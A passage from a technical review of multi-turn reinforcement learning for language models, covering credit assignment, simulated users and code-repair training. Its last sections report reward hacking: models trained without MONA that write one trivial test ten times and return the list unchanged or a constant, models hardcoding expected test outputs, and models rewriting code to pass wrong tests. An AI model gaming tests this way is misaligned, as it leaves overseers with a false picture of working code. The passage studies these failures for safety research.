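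The short conversations also weaken the test of credit assignment. If the trained turn is chosen uniformly at random, about 28% of the multi-turn mixed examples have a turn after the trained response, compared with about 54% of REFUEL's. The remaining examples have no later turns for which the response could get credit.

REFUEL and the last-turn online method are better matched, since both trained on about 64,000 conversations with nearly the same mix of lengths. The 2.4-point difference between their averages is therefore the least confounded estimate of what credit for later turns adds, but it is small enough to be chance. With 500 test conversations, the standard error is about 2.2 points for a single win rate and about 3.1 points for the difference between two independent win rates. Averaging over five turns of the same conversations reduces these errors by an unknown amount. The 10-point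 gap at turn 5 between REFUEL and ordinary training is much harder to attribute to the choice of test prompts, although these standard errors do not include variation between training runs.

Gao and colleagues conclude that training on the policy's own contexts consistently beats training on dataset contexts. Their averages for two other single-turn algorithms, RLOO and DPO, do not fully support this.

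| Contexts and trained response | RLOO | DPO | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset contexts, last response | 44.3% | 51.6% | 51.5% |
| On-policy contexts, last response | 48.0% | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| Dataset contexts, any response | 50.2% | 52.7% | 54.2% |

With RLOO, dataset contexts with credit for later turns did better than on-policy contexts without it. The order was reversed with DPO, and the two did equally well with REBEL. For all three algorithms, changing either the contexts or the credit improved on the first row. These results are reasonable evidence that both matter in this simulation, but they don't show which matters more. The two last-turn RLOO policies lost to the original model more often than they won, so the choice of algorithm had as large an effect as the choice of objective.

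The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, tested without this training, won 70.4% of comparisons at turn 1 and 55.4% at turn 5. The much smaller REFUEL model overtook it at turns 4 and 5, but the larger model averaged higher, 61.2% against 56.6%. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model averaged 55.4%, so REFUEL improved on the Llama 3 model only slightly more than Meta's next release did.

### When the user's questions are fixed in advance

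In a second set of experiments, Gao and colleagues replaced the simulated user with the user's messages from existing conversations, which the policy answered in order. Each answer stayed in the transcript but did not change the user's next message.

| Method | Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues | UltraInteract |
|---|---|---|
| REBEL, last-turn mixed | 79.6% | 70.4% |
| REBEL, last-turn online | 80.2% | 73.4% |
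| REBEL, multi-turn mixed | 78.6% | 34.4% |
| REFUEL | 82.8% | 79.6% |

A clarifying question has little value in this setting because the user's messages are scripted. If the assistant asked which deposit the user meant, and the next scripted message was "Make it firmer", the user would still reply "Make it firmer". REFUEL's lead must therefore come mostly from how well the policy's own messages fit together. Examples from the experiment with a simulated user suggest one way this could happen. The other methods often recalculated an answer at every turn, while REFUEL's responses were shorter and built on what the model had already worked out.

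On UltraInteract, crediting later turns while using dataset contexts made the model worse. The REBEL version won only 34.4% of comparisons with the original model, and the RLOO version won 33.3%. The same combination had helped when a simulated user was present, and it did about as well as the other baselines on Anthropic's dialogues. The cause is unclear, but the result shows that credit for later turns does not reliably improve a policy on its own.

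The reward model and GPT-4 also ranked different policies best on UltraInteract. The reward model gave its highest average score, 0.93, to the REBEL policy from last-turn mixed training and 0.87 to REFUEL, but GPT-4 chose REFUEL's conversations much more often. Some of the difference between the methods may therefore come from how much each exploits errors in the reward model.

### Deploying, fitting and optimising

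REFUEL needs a user who can reply during training, because each example requires two continuations. IterPO, from Jiang and colleagues, needs only logged conversations. Their experiments include a baseline that differs from IterPO only in its discount factor.

In each round of the experiments, the current policy negotiated with a fixed partner four times in each of 100 scenarios. The program labelled each of the policy's messages with its discounted return at γ = 0.9. It then fitted the Q-function, a small network on top of a frozen copy of the policy's language model, to these labels.

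GRPO then sampled eight responses to each logged context and used their Q-function scores to update the policy, without further replies from the partner. The next round deployed the new policy and fitted a new Q-function from scratch.

Jiang and colleagues ran four rounds and suggest that a company could run each round as an A/B test, in which some of its users talk to the new policy for days or weeks. *Aligning LLMs Toward Multi-Turn Conversational Outcomes Using Iterative RLHF* calls the same approach Iterative GRPO and tests it on simulated conversations between sales agents and customers.

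### What the baseline with γ = 0 learns from

The baseline, ST-GRPO, sets γ to 0 and leaves everything else unchanged. The six negotiation games give a reward only when the negotiation ends, so ST-GRPO gives a message a positive label only if that message or the partner's next reply closes the deal. It labels all earlier messages zero. The fitted function therefore estimates the chance that a message closes a deal immediately, multiplied by the deal's value.

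This makes ST-GRPO more short-sighted than ordinary RLHF, where raters can give some credit for what is likely to follow. In ST-GRPO, a question about the partner's priorities scores zero however useful the answer turns out to be. Breaking off the negotiation also scores zero, which is no worse than the score for a message that keeps the talks going.

In a context where no message could close a deal, the fitted scores of different messages differ only because of estimation error. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of these scores, which would enlarge the errors and could push the policy in arbitrary directions.

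### Results in six negotiation games

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model played both sides of every game, but training changed only one side. The table gives the average discounted return in 100 scenarios not used in training, with standard errors over three training runs.

| Game | What a deal earns the trained side | Before training | ST-GRPO (γ = 0) | IterPO (γ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
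| Craigslist | Sale price divided by asking price | 0.36 | 0.54 ± 0.00 | 0.55 ± 0.01 |
| Ultimatum | Share of the money divided by an equal share | 0.80 | 0.94 ± 0.05 | 0.99 ± 0.00 |
| Deal or No Deal | Value of books, hats and balls received | 0.52 | 0.58 ± 0.06 | 0.70 ± 0.01 |
| CaSiNo | Value of food, water and firewood received | 0.38 | 0.46 ± 0.03 | 0.45 ± 0.03 |
| Job Interview | Recruiter's score for salary and four other terms | 0.25 | 0.28 ± 0.04 | 0.35 ± 0.03 |
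| Alliance | Points from five project decisions, if above a minimum | 0.48 | 0.55 ± 0.02 | 0.65 ± 0.01 |

The two methods performed almost equally well in Craigslist and CaSiNo. IterPO did much better in Deal or No Deal and Alliance, and its gains in the other two games were smaller, with relatively large errors.

The discount helps explain why ST-GRPO does well in Craigslist. At γ = 0.9, a seller who waits one more turn loses a tenth of the final reward, so waiting helps only if it raises the expected price by more than 11%. Closing the sale quickly is therefore close to the best strategy, and ST-GRPO's labels reward quick sales. In games with several issues, the agent can improve a deal more by first learning what the partner wants. This fits the larger gains in Deal or No Deal and Job Interview, though CaSiNo also has several issues and shows no gain.

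The CaSiNo results do not rule out a benefit from giving credit to earlier messages. Another baseline, MT-KTO, labels every message in a successful negotiation good and every message in a failed one bad. It reached 0.54, well above ST-GRPO and IterPO. ArCHer, an older method that learns a Q-function in a different way, reached 0.53.

The results also depend on which checkpoint and model Jiang and colleagues tested. The table uses the checkpoint with the best return during training. After the fourth round, ST-GRPO had dropped to 0.36 in Deal or No Deal, while IterPO was still at 0.70. In Alliance, IterPO had dropped to 0.51, below ST-GRPO's 0.55. On the training scenarios, the gap in Deal or No Deal was only 0.04. When the team trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model instead, this gap disappeared (0.38 against 0.39), but the gap in Alliance grew (0.83 against 0.43). IterPO led by at least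 0.05 in all these comparisons only in Ultimatum and Job Interview.

Single-turn and whole-conversation optimisation can produce different results even when their optimal policies are the same. In Alliance, the scenario generator gives both sides their highest score for the first option on every issue, although each side is told that the other probably has opposing preferences. Proposing the first option on every issue is best for both sides and could close the deal at once, so a policy that maximises immediate reward should make the same proposal as one that maximises reward over the whole conversation.

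ST-GRPO's lower return in Alliance may instead be due to having fewer positive labels to learn from. At γ = 0, a successful negotiation gives one positive label, while at γ = 0.9 every message in it gets one. This difference would favour IterPO even in tasks where looking ahead does not change the best response.

Both methods also need some successful negotiations to start with. The small Llama model's return in CaSiNo was 0.02 before training, and IterPO raised it to only 0.06. Jiang and colleagues suggest additional prompting or supervised training for models that almost never reach a deal.

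IterPO's policies reached deals sooner and on better terms. Jiang and colleagues had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, compare 300 matched pairs of negotiations from before and after training. In Deal or No Deal, the trained policy revealed its item values in 57% of negotiations, down from 71%, and used information from the partner in 91%, up from 83%. In Job Interview, it conceded on issues the candidate cared about in 80% of negotiations, up from 52%.

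In one Deal or No Deal scenario, the original model and its partner exchanged 11 messages of repeated calculations and never agreed. After the partner stated its priorities, the trained policy immediately proposed a split worth 8 points to each side, which the partner accepted.

These comparisons do not include ST-GRPO, so they cannot show that credit for later turns caused the changes. The games also leave little room for learning when to ask a question. In the four games with several issues, a scripted opening message asks what the partner wants, so the policy has this information before it makes its first choice. Removing the scripted message would better test the kind of decision in the landlord example.

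### Judging whole conversations or single responses

The experiments so far vary how training uses a score, but experiments can also vary how much of the conversation judges base their preferences on. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) compared preferences between complete conversations with preferences between single responses. They argue that raters find it very hard to choose between an answer and a clarifying question without seeing what follows.

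The researchers built an environment called Education Dialogue, in which a teacher model explains a topic such as photosynthesis to a student model. Each student has a preferred way of learning, such as class discussion or hands-on work, and may become anxious or rude if the teacher uses another. The teacher isn't told this preference at the start, so a good first response may be one that helps reveal it. Gemini Ultra, a large Google model, wrote the original conversations and supplied the preferences between conversations, and the researchers trained much smaller T5 models to play the teacher and the student.

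The team collected preferences between single responses in two ways. In the first, the judge read the conversation so far and two possible next messages from the teacher, then chose the one it predicted would lead to a better interaction. Because the judge had to make this forecast, the baseline takes some account of later turns. In the second, both conversations continued to the end before the judge compared them, which gives a noisy comparison of the responses' Q-values under the policy that generated the data.

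One method, multi-turn RLHF, learns from preferences between complete conversations. It fits an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model to whole conversations and uses a value network to assign credit to each turn.

The other method, multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO), compares pairs of conversations instead of giving each one a fixed score. The policy holds two conversations from the same opening, and a model estimates the probability that the judge would prefer one to the other. A response's Q-value is the probability that the conversation following it would be preferred to a complete conversation by the current policy, minus the expected penalties for moving away from the reference policy.

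The opponent improves as the policy does. Shani and colleagues prove that, if training can adjust each context separately, the policy converges to a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no other policy would beat it more than half the time once the penalties are included. Its KL divergence from the equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as 1/t, where t is the number of updates. A variant, MTPO-τ, uses a mixture of the current and reference policies as the opponent.

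Gemini Ultra then compared 1,000 conversations from each method with conversations from a policy trained with RLHF on the forecasts about single responses.

| Method trained on complete conversations | Wins with 770 million parameters | Wins with 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn RLHF | 54.8% | 82.0% |
| MTPO-τ | 72.3% | 95.1% |

The published table gives 6.9% for the reverse of the last comparison, which implies 93.1% rather than 95.1%, but the difference is too small to matter. In a larger comparison with a weaker judge and three training runs per method, multi-turn RLHF won 60% of the time and MTPO-τ won 65%.

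This effect is large, but looking further ahead alone does not explain it. In the larger comparison, the policy trained on single responses with completed continuations won only 48.5% of the time against the one trained on forecasts, so showing the judge how both conversations ended brought no improvement.

Shani and colleagues suggest that those comparisons go out of date because they estimate values under an earlier policy. The conversation-level methods keep updating their value estimates as the policy changes. This explanation fits the two-step landlord example, where the question looks worse until the policy learns to use the answer. But the experiment does not test it separately from the other explanations they suggest, such as that an accurate reward model is harder to learn for single responses.

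The preference model alone does not explain MTPO's success either. When the researchers trained a policy using a preference model with forecasts about single responses, it won only 37% of the time against the RLHF policy trained on the same kind of data. They think the method optimised an inaccurate model more aggressively.

The win rates are also hard to reconcile with a single scale of quality. Against the teacher model before reinforcement learning, the RLHF policy trained on forecasts won 84% of the time and multi-turn RLHF won 79%. If each policy had a single quality score, the first would be expected to win most direct comparisons between the two, but multi-turn RLHF won 60% of them. A method that learns from direct comparisons has a natural advantage when preferences follow this pattern.

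A second environment, in which a model sells cars, has no baseline trained on single responses and tests only whether preferences can replace a known numerical reward. Using preference data, MTPO reached an average sale price of 58.6 in the environment's units, and multi-turn RLHF reached 53.2. Ordinary reinforcement learning with direct access to prices reached 58.4.

### How well a simulated user represents a real one

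With a simulator, researchers can use the same users for every training method and restart from exactly the same context. They can then compare methods to see whether training finds a better conversational strategy when one exists, since the correct objective alone does not guarantee that it will.

In all three sets of experiments, the same model played the other party in training and in testing, so the size of the gain is specific to that simulated partner. Testing on new prompts and scenarios shows that a policy has not merely memorised its training conversations, but the policy may still have learned habits that work only on that partner. Testing with a different partner, or with people, would help separate these habits from more general conversational skill.

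Some simulators lack the features that make planning useful. Gao and colleagues instruct the model to pretend to be the user and write the next question. They give it no goal or private facts, and it cannot leave before the conversation reaches its set length. If an assistant asked which deposit the email concerned, the simulator would have to invent an answer. A draft based on a guess could hardly be wrong, because the simulated user has no situation for it to contradict. This kind of simulator probably understates the value of asking questions.

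Negotiation partners have private preferences and can walk away. A program calculates the reward without a judge, but the reward measures only what the trained side gets. In Ultimatum, the two sides divide a fixed amount of money, so once they agree, every extra dollar for the trained side comes from the partner. A higher return there does not mean that the trained model would serve a user better.

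The simulated student in Education Dialogue learned from conversations in which Gemini generated both sides, so it reflects how Gemini portrays an anxious or disengaged student. The judge's instructions also emphasise qualities other than the student's understanding of the topic, such as enthusiasm and encouraging questions. The results therefore show that training produced conversations Gemini preferred, not that students would learn more.

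Small errors in a simulator can change which action is best. In the original landlord example, asking has a return of 1.3 if the user answers the question, and drafting has a return of 1.1. Suppose the simulated user always answers, but one in four real users leaves when asked, making the second turn worth nothing for those users. The real average return from asking is then 0.3 + 0.75 = 1.05, so drafting is better.

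More generally, if the value of the second turn lies between 0 and 1, its expected value can be wrong by at most the total variation distance between simulated and real reactions. Asking leads by 0.2, so it is the better choice under both simulated and real reactions if the distances after the draft and after the question add up to less than 0.2. In longer conversations, errors can accumulate because an unrealistic reply at one turn changes the context of every later turn.

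Jiang and colleagues similarly say that user simulators are hard to build and validate, and that many specialised tasks have none. They designed IterPO so that logs of real conversations could replace the simulator, but in their experiments a language model still plays every partner.

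## Experiments with code, where the next attempt can repair the last

Code avoids the problem of simulating a user, because the same program can run the tests in training and in use. In multi-turn code generation, the model reads a programming problem and writes a complete program. A computer runs it on a few public tests and returns the result, such as an error message or an input that gave the wrong output. The model then writes another complete program, with the problem, its earlier attempts and their results in its context. In the usual version, this continues until a program passes the public tests or the model runs out of turns, and the final program counts as correct if it passes hidden tests.

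The policy still produces its own contexts here, so the problem is sequential, but two research groups have argued that scoring each program separately is enough.

### What one-step recoverability guarantees

Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards*, base the argument on one-step recoverability, the idea that a correct program is always one response away, however bad the earlier attempts were. Their formal definition is a bound on the optimal advantage, A*. As printed, it requires A* to be at most 1, which is true of every task because A* is never positive. Chen and colleagues restate it as

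−1 ≤ A*(x, y) ≤ 0,

so no response costs more than 1 in optimal return.

Jain and colleagues argue that code generation meets the definition because a program's correctness depends only on the problem, not on earlier attempts. With a score of 1 for a correct program and 0 for any other, they conclude that Q*(x, y) equals the program's own score. A* is then that score minus the best available score, so it lies between −1 and 0.

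The equation for Q* is correct only on the last turn or when γ = 0. If a program is wrong but another turn remains, an optimal policy writes a correct program next, so the wrong program has a Q* of γ, not 0. Its advantage is γ − 1, so at γ = 1 a failed attempt does not lower the return. Chen and colleagues instead add up a score for every turn, so a wrong program does lose that turn's score. The bound holds under either way of scoring.

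The bound limits how much an error can reduce the total reward, but it does not show that maximising immediate reward is optimal. The two-turn landlord example satisfies the bound, since drafting reduces the total by 0.2 and no second response can reduce it by more than 1. Yet the greedy policy, which picks the response with the highest immediate score, still makes the error of drafting.

The definition even allows errors that nothing can repair. Suppose an agent earns 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise, and its first command deletes the only copy of the data. The mistake reduces the agent's reward by at most 1, so the task counts as one-step recoverable. So does any other task whose total reward always lies between 0 and 1, including Jain and colleagues' own version of code generation, which ends at the first success. The definition excludes a task only when rewards add up over several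 turns and one mistake could reduce the total by more than 1.

In coding tasks, the model can still write a correct program after any failed attempt. For a given number of remaining turns, the best future reward it can get is therefore the same whatever it wrote before, which is one of the conditions under which maximising immediate reward is optimal. This depends on the problem statement containing everything the model needs, which the request for a landlord email does not.

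"Available" also means only that some policy could write the program. A real model's chance of writing it may depend on how informative the last failure was. Suppose a clever program passes 30% of the time, but its failures are hard to diagnose and the model repairs only 20% of them. The chance of success within two turns is 0.3 + 0.7 · 0.2 = 0.44. A plainer program passes 20% of the time, but the model repairs half of its failures, so the chance is 0.2 + 0.8 · 0.5 = 0.60. Training on immediate scores still favours the clever program. Experiments are needed to measure how often real models face such a choice.

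### Imitating the best program found

Jain and colleagues' method, μCode, alternates between training two models, a generator and a verifier. The generator attempts each training problem over several turns. The verifier learns from the test results to score a program using only the problem and the program itself. For each problem, the verifier selects the highest-scoring program the generator has written so far. The generator is then trained to produce that program in every context it reached for the problem, however many failed attempts that context contains.

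This is imitation of a greedy expert, and the paper bounds its loss with the performance difference lemma. If the trained policy departs from an optimal expert with probability ε per turn, in the contexts it visits itself, and each departure adds at most 1 to the loss, then the loss over T turns is at most εT. The full bound is O(T), with an extra term for the learner's average regret over the training rounds. If one error could spoil every later turn, each departure could add up to T, and the bound would grow with T².

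This works only if the expert is optimal, which the greedy expert in the landlord example is not.

Jain and colleagues trained Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 374 problems from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. They tested the models on 500 other MBPP problems and on the 164 problems of HumanEval, a similar benchmark. One baseline, Multi-STaR, fine-tunes the model on its own multi-turn attempts that ended in a correct program. The table shows the percentage of problems solved within three turns, with one program per turn.

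| | MBPP, 1B | HumanEval, 1B | MBPP, 8B | HumanEval, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.9 | 29.3 | 58.9 | 60.4 |
| Multi-STaR | 36.7 | 33.5 | 57.7 | 59.8 |
| μCode | 37.9 | 35.4 | 62.3 | 57.9 |

The 8B model improved on MBPP but dropped on HumanEval, from 60.4% to below the 59.8% it had scored with a single attempt before training. The drop is about four problems, so it may be chance, or the model may have adapted to MBPP's style of problem. When the verifier chose among five programs at each turn, μCode with the 1B model led Multi-STaR by 2.8 points on MBPP and 2.1 on HumanEval. With the 8B model, it was 0.2 points ahead on MBPP and 1.0 behind on HumanEval.

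Another result is hard to reconcile with the theory. The 1B model did worse when the researchers replaced the verifier's choice with a program known to be correct. Both versions imitate a greedy expert, and the known-correct program is the more reliable target, so some of μCode's gain must come from the particular programs the verifier selects.

None of these baselines uses reinforcement learning with credit for later turns, so the experiment cannot show whether such credit would have helped. HumanEval is also now too easy to reveal differences between newer models. *Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3 8B solves 91% of the benchmark's problems on the first attempt without further training.

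### One new program for each frozen history

COBALT, from Chen and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning but limits each episode to one response. A reference model first makes 16 attempts of up to three turns each at every training problem. The researchers keep only attempts that contain at least one correct program, drop problems that are too easy, and cut the remaining attempts into partial histories, which stay fixed during training. The model being trained reads one of these histories, writes one new program and receives a reward for it. GRPO compares 16 such programs written from the same history.

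The reward is mainly a step function of the share of hidden tests passed. Chen and colleagues avoided using the share itself because models trained on it learned to keep producing partly correct programs. They also add a tenth of the improvement over the best earlier program in the history. Unless the reward reaches its upper or lower limit, this addition does not credit progress across turns, because the earlier program's score is the same for all 16 new programs and cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average.

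The main test used 175 recent competition problems from LiveCodeBench, with a first program and eight revisions for each. COBALT raised the share solved from 22.7% to 31.7% for R1-Distill 8B, a Llama model trained for reasoning (a gain of 9.0 points, 95% interval 8.0 to 10.2), and from 32.3% to 38.5% for Qwen3 8B (6.2 points, 5.1 to 7.3). The intervals account for randomness in sampling programs from the trained models, but not for differences between training runs or in the choice of problems.

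Training on first attempts alone produces some of the gain. Chen and colleagues also trained both models this way, and COBALT's lead over those versions was 4.0 and 3.8 points. Training the Qwen3 version further with COBALT raised its first-attempt score by only 1.0 point, from 29.8% to 30.8%, but raised its score after eight revisions by 3.3 points, from 34.6% to 38.0%. So the model mostly got better at repairing programs, even though it never made a second attempt within a training episode.

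The comparison with multi-turn training is much weaker evidence. After three revisions, COBALT's Qwen3 model solved 34.9% of LiveCodeBench problems. Starting from the same model, Wang and colleagues had reported 30.5% for multi-turn GRPO and 33.1% for their own method, VeRPO. Chen and colleagues say this is not a controlled comparison, because the training data and settings differ. The test problems may differ too, because Wang and colleagues say theirs date from May 2023 to April 2025, while Chen and colleagues used only those from January to April 2025.

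COBALT does have a practical advantage, since during training the model never has to wait for one program's test results before writing the next. Collecting the histories still takes time, but it happens only once.

Chen and colleagues also grouped 250 held-out problems by "recoverability", the share of the reference model's 16 attempts that contained a correct program. The table compares the Qwen3 model trained on first attempts with the same model after COBALT.

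| Attempts containing a correct program | Before COBALT | After COBALT |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 2.1% | 7.9% |
| 25–50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |
| 50–75% | 52.2% | 68.5% |
| Over 75% | 87.4% | 92.6% |

COBALT helped in every group, and most where the reference model sometimes succeeded. But an attempt counts as recoverable even if its first program was already correct, so the measure reflects how hard a problem is as much as whether the model can recover from a mistake. On the hardest problems, the model still failed more than nine times in ten, even though correct programs existed for them too.

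A model that learns to use feedback better can also come to trust it too much. For 184 problems, Chen and colleagues swapped the expected outputs of two public tests, making both wrong. They counted revisions in which the model saw a wrong test and changed its program to pass it, while still passing all the correct public tests. After first-attempt training followed by COBALT, the count rose from 61 to 196 for R1-Distill and from 229 to 855 for Qwen3. With 16 attempts per problem and eight revisions per attempt, 855 is about 3.6% of all revisions. Qwen3's share of problems solved fell from 47.0% at the first program to 41.4% after eight revisions.

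Stronger programmers may also be more likely to meet this definition, because they more often pass the correct tests as well. The comparison included no model with the same kind of training over multiple turns, so the rise is weak evidence about single-step credit in particular. The remedy was easy to apply to frozen histories. The researchers put false test results into some of them and still rewarded programs that were actually correct. The counts fell to 119 and 85, and the Qwen3 model now improved from 47.7% to 50.5% over its revisions despite the wrong tests.

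### Credit for useful failures

Single-step credit looks less adequate when the best program is too hard to write in one attempt. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. A kernel that works earns 0.3 points plus its speed relative to a standard implementation, and there is nearly always a faster one to find. The researchers first scored each kernel separately, but this gave no credit to weak early kernels that led to fast ones later. They then settled on crediting each kernel with its own score plus a discounted sum of the later scores.

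They compared the resulting model with one trained only on first attempts. Each model made 16 attempts of eight turns at each of 100 tasks. Both wrote a working kernel for 82% of tasks, but the fastest kernel for each task averaged 1.10 times the standard speed after multi-turn training and 0.85 times after single-turn training. Averaged over all attempts, the speeds were closer, at 0.40 and 0.35 times the standard. With only one turn allowed, the single-turn model was slightly ahead.

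The single-turn model had no failed kernels in its training contexts, so the models in this comparison differ in context as well as in how credit is assigned. Baronio and colleagues tested several formulas over eight turns and got the best results from a discounted sum of scores with γ = 0.4, which gives a score three turns later 6.4% of its weight. Some credit for later turns helped, but raising the discount factor to 0.8 did not help more.

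*MURPHY* (2025) gives similar credit in ordinary programming. The model writes several programs, and for each one that fails, it sees the test results and writes several repairs. In the main version, the failed program then receives the score of its best repair. This score is optimistic because a failed program can often get full credit even though a single retry would usually fail. For example, if each of eight repairs has a 20% chance of passing, at least one passes 83% of the time. With Qwen3 4B on LiveCodeBench, *MURPHY* reports gains over earlier methods, including μCode, of 4.4 points on medium problems and 4.2 on hard ones after five attempts.

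Wang and colleagues give a closer comparison of the two kinds of credit, because every version of their model trained on its own attempts of up to four turns. One reward scores each program by the tests it passes, with more weight on tests the model rarely passes. The other gives the whole attempt a single reward if its last program passes every test. On Codeforces competition problems, the model solved 37.6% when trained with only the per-program reward, 34.7% with only the whole-attempt reward and 40.4% with both. The order was the same on the other four benchmarks.

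Per-program credit also rewards partial success, an advantage here that is unrelated to how many later attempts it takes into account. Results also depended heavily on how this credit was calculated. When Wang and colleagues replaced the weighted score with the plain share of tests passed, the Codeforces result fell from 37.6% to 29.4%, a larger change than the difference between the two kinds of credit.

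### Better recovery without better single steps

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* examines which decisions improve when a model trains on whole attempts. Its main models are Qwen3 4B and 8B, trained using GRPO with a single reward for success at the end. The tasks include programming with up to ten turns and FrozenLake, a grid where the agent must reach a goal while avoiding holes.

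To compare single steps fairly, the researchers collected equal numbers of contexts from the 4B model's attempts before and after training. In each context, both versions produced 16 possible next steps. The researchers scored each program by the share of tests it passed. In FrozenLake, they could calculate the exact Q* of every move. They then repeated the comparison in contexts where they had inserted an error, either by having a smaller model damage a program or by making a move away from the goal.

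| | Programming | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| Contexts where the trained model's next step was better | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| The same, after an inserted error | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Success from the error onwards, before training | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Success from the error onwards, after training | 38.5% | 51.3% |

In ordinary contexts, the trained model's next step was worse slightly more often than it was better. Its advantage appeared after errors and late in an attempt, and the study concludes that multi-turn training mainly improves recovery and long-horizon execution. The inserted errors only approximate the mistakes a model makes itself. But in a separate test on tool use, where the failed calls came from the models' own attempts, the trained model corrected 41.4% of them at the next step, compared with 27.2% for the original model.

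During training on the programming task, the reward for whole attempts rose by 0.331 while the average quality of single programs fell by 0.097. The objective helps explain this difference because, as described earlier, a failed program does not lower the reward if the model succeeds on a later turn, which leaves little incentive to improve early programs. The drop in quality becomes visible when the model has few turns. The next table shows how often at least one of eight attempts by the 4B model solved a programming problem.

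| Share of the ten turns allowed | Before training | After standard training | After training with varied limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 34.0% | 29.2% | 38.1% |
| 50% | 43.5% | 48.0% | 54.3% |
| 75% | 47.3% | 56.0% | 60.5% |
| 100% | 48.3% | 59.0% | 61.2% |

With a quarter of the turns, the model did worse after standard training than before it. The last column shows results for the researchers' remedy, BudgetMix, which sets a random turn limit for each training problem and tells the model the limit. An early failure then sometimes means the model gets no reward, and the quality of single programs no longer declined.

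These findings count against the idea that multi-turn training works by making every step better, but they are compatible with COBALT's results. In the programming task, the trained model does better after an error partly because its next program gets a higher immediate score. Single-step training can reward that improvement if its contexts contain failed programs, as COBALT's do. The study did not train a model in this way, so it cannot separate the effect of practising on failures from the effect of giving credit across turns.

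## Experiments on the incentives that short-sighted training removes

A policy that gets no credit for later turns can fail to learn useful behaviour, such as asking about the deposit or writing a program whose failure is easy to diagnose. Its training also gives it no incentive to learn behaviour that raises later scores in ways nobody wants. Suppose the judge of the second turn scores an email only against what the user has asked for by then. An assistant trained on whole conversations could learn to open with "Shall I keep it to one polite line?", because a user who agrees has set a task that is easy to do perfectly. At γ = 0, the question gets no credit for the email's score.

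*Reward hacking* is behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the designers would reject if they understood it. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) separate single-step hacks, such as a flattering reply, from multi-step hacks, such as the leading question followed by the easy email. A multi-step hack needs at least two steps that would not earn the reward on their own. They argue that people can judge one step more reliably than a long plan, because early steps in a plan can weaken the checks on later ones or lead to situations no person has met before.

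### A forecast in place of later rewards

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each turn, it trains the policy to maximise

r_MONA(x, y) = r_I(x, y) + r_A(x, y).

Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is the approval, an overseer's forecast of how much the response will help later. The overseer can be a person, a language model or a prediction market, and can take as long as the forecast needs, but must not see what happened after the response. Across turns, γ is 0.

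In a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah call this "foresight-via-reward" and contrast it with "foresight-via-optimization", where training itself passes later rewards back to earlier actions. A MONA policy maximises its immediate score, but that score includes a forecast of future value, so with a perfect forecast the policy would reach the sequential optimum.

The paper's incentive theorem uses a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which quantities affect which others. A decision has a *control incentive* on a quantity if a path of arrows leads from the decision, through that quantity, to a reward that counts in the decision's objective. In ordinary training over many turns, a response affects the next context, which affects the next reward and the context after that. All these rewards count, so the response has a control incentive on every later context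 and reward. Under MONA, the response has no control incentive on later contexts, because only the current turn's immediate reward and approval count, and no arrow leads from a later context to either of them.

The incentive to influence the approval itself remains, because a response that convinces the overseer it will be useful scores as well as one that will be useful.

The theorem also describes what the objective rewards, which may differ from what the trained policy does. A policy can learn the first step of a hack because that step scores well by itself, which leaves only the remaining steps to learn. A model may also pursue goals across turns that it acquired in earlier training, although MONA gives it no reward for doing so. Looking further ahead does not always earn more reward, either. Farquhar and colleagues construct a short task in which a policy that looks one step ahead earns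 91 and a policy that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

### Tests that almost any program can pass

The main experiment with a language model has two steps. Gemini 1.5 Flash first reads a programming problem and writes ten tests for it. Then it reads its own tests and writes a program. Another copy of Gemini scores the tests for validity and correctness, but not for whether they cover the whole problem. The program's score is the share of the model's own tests that it passes, minus 0.002 for each character of code. The tests' score counts a tenth as much as the program's.

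Farquhar and colleagues trained ten models with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten with MONA on 649 problems, and held back another 500 for evaluation. Both methods used the same scores, and in both, the current policy wrote the tests that became the context for the program. The only difference was that ordinary training credited the tests with the program's score as well as their own, while MONA credited them only with their own.

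After about 500 training steps, the ordinary models were hacking the reward. For a problem that asked for a function to sort a list, one model wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged. This earned slightly more than a correct program would have, because leaving out the sorting command saved eight characters, which added 0.016 to the reward. The MONA model's program for the same problem sorted the list. Later in training, the ordinary models settled on repeating one test and returning a constant.

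The ordinary models got higher scores on their own tests but did worse than the MONA models on high-quality tests that neither had seen. An early sign of the hack appeared after 300 to 400 steps, before it was clear from the scores. For a problem about capitalising the first and last letter of every word, an ordinary model tested only single words and an empty string, while a MONA model also tested full sentences and single letters.

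MONA did not directly reward these broader tests, since the overseer could give full marks for correctness to ten copies of a trivial but correct test. The MONA models probably kept writing broader tests because the original model already did and nothing in training discouraged it. The hack appeared during training under both methods, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers prompted it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement. Without that prompt, ordinary training still produced the hack, but the model had nothing new to learn from MONA. The experiment is therefore good evidence that removing credit for later rewards can prevent a hack, but weaker evidence about how much a capable model can learn this way.

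The paper's other two environments, a loan-review task and a small gridworld, gave the same contrast between ordinary training and MONA.

### What a single response can still do

MONA does not prevent reward hacks that fit inside one response. In the programming task, a model could write code that recognises each test input and returns the expected answer. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah report that some models did this, although the penalty for long code made it a poor strategy. Flattery is an example in conversation, because a user who enjoys a compliment can reward it immediately.

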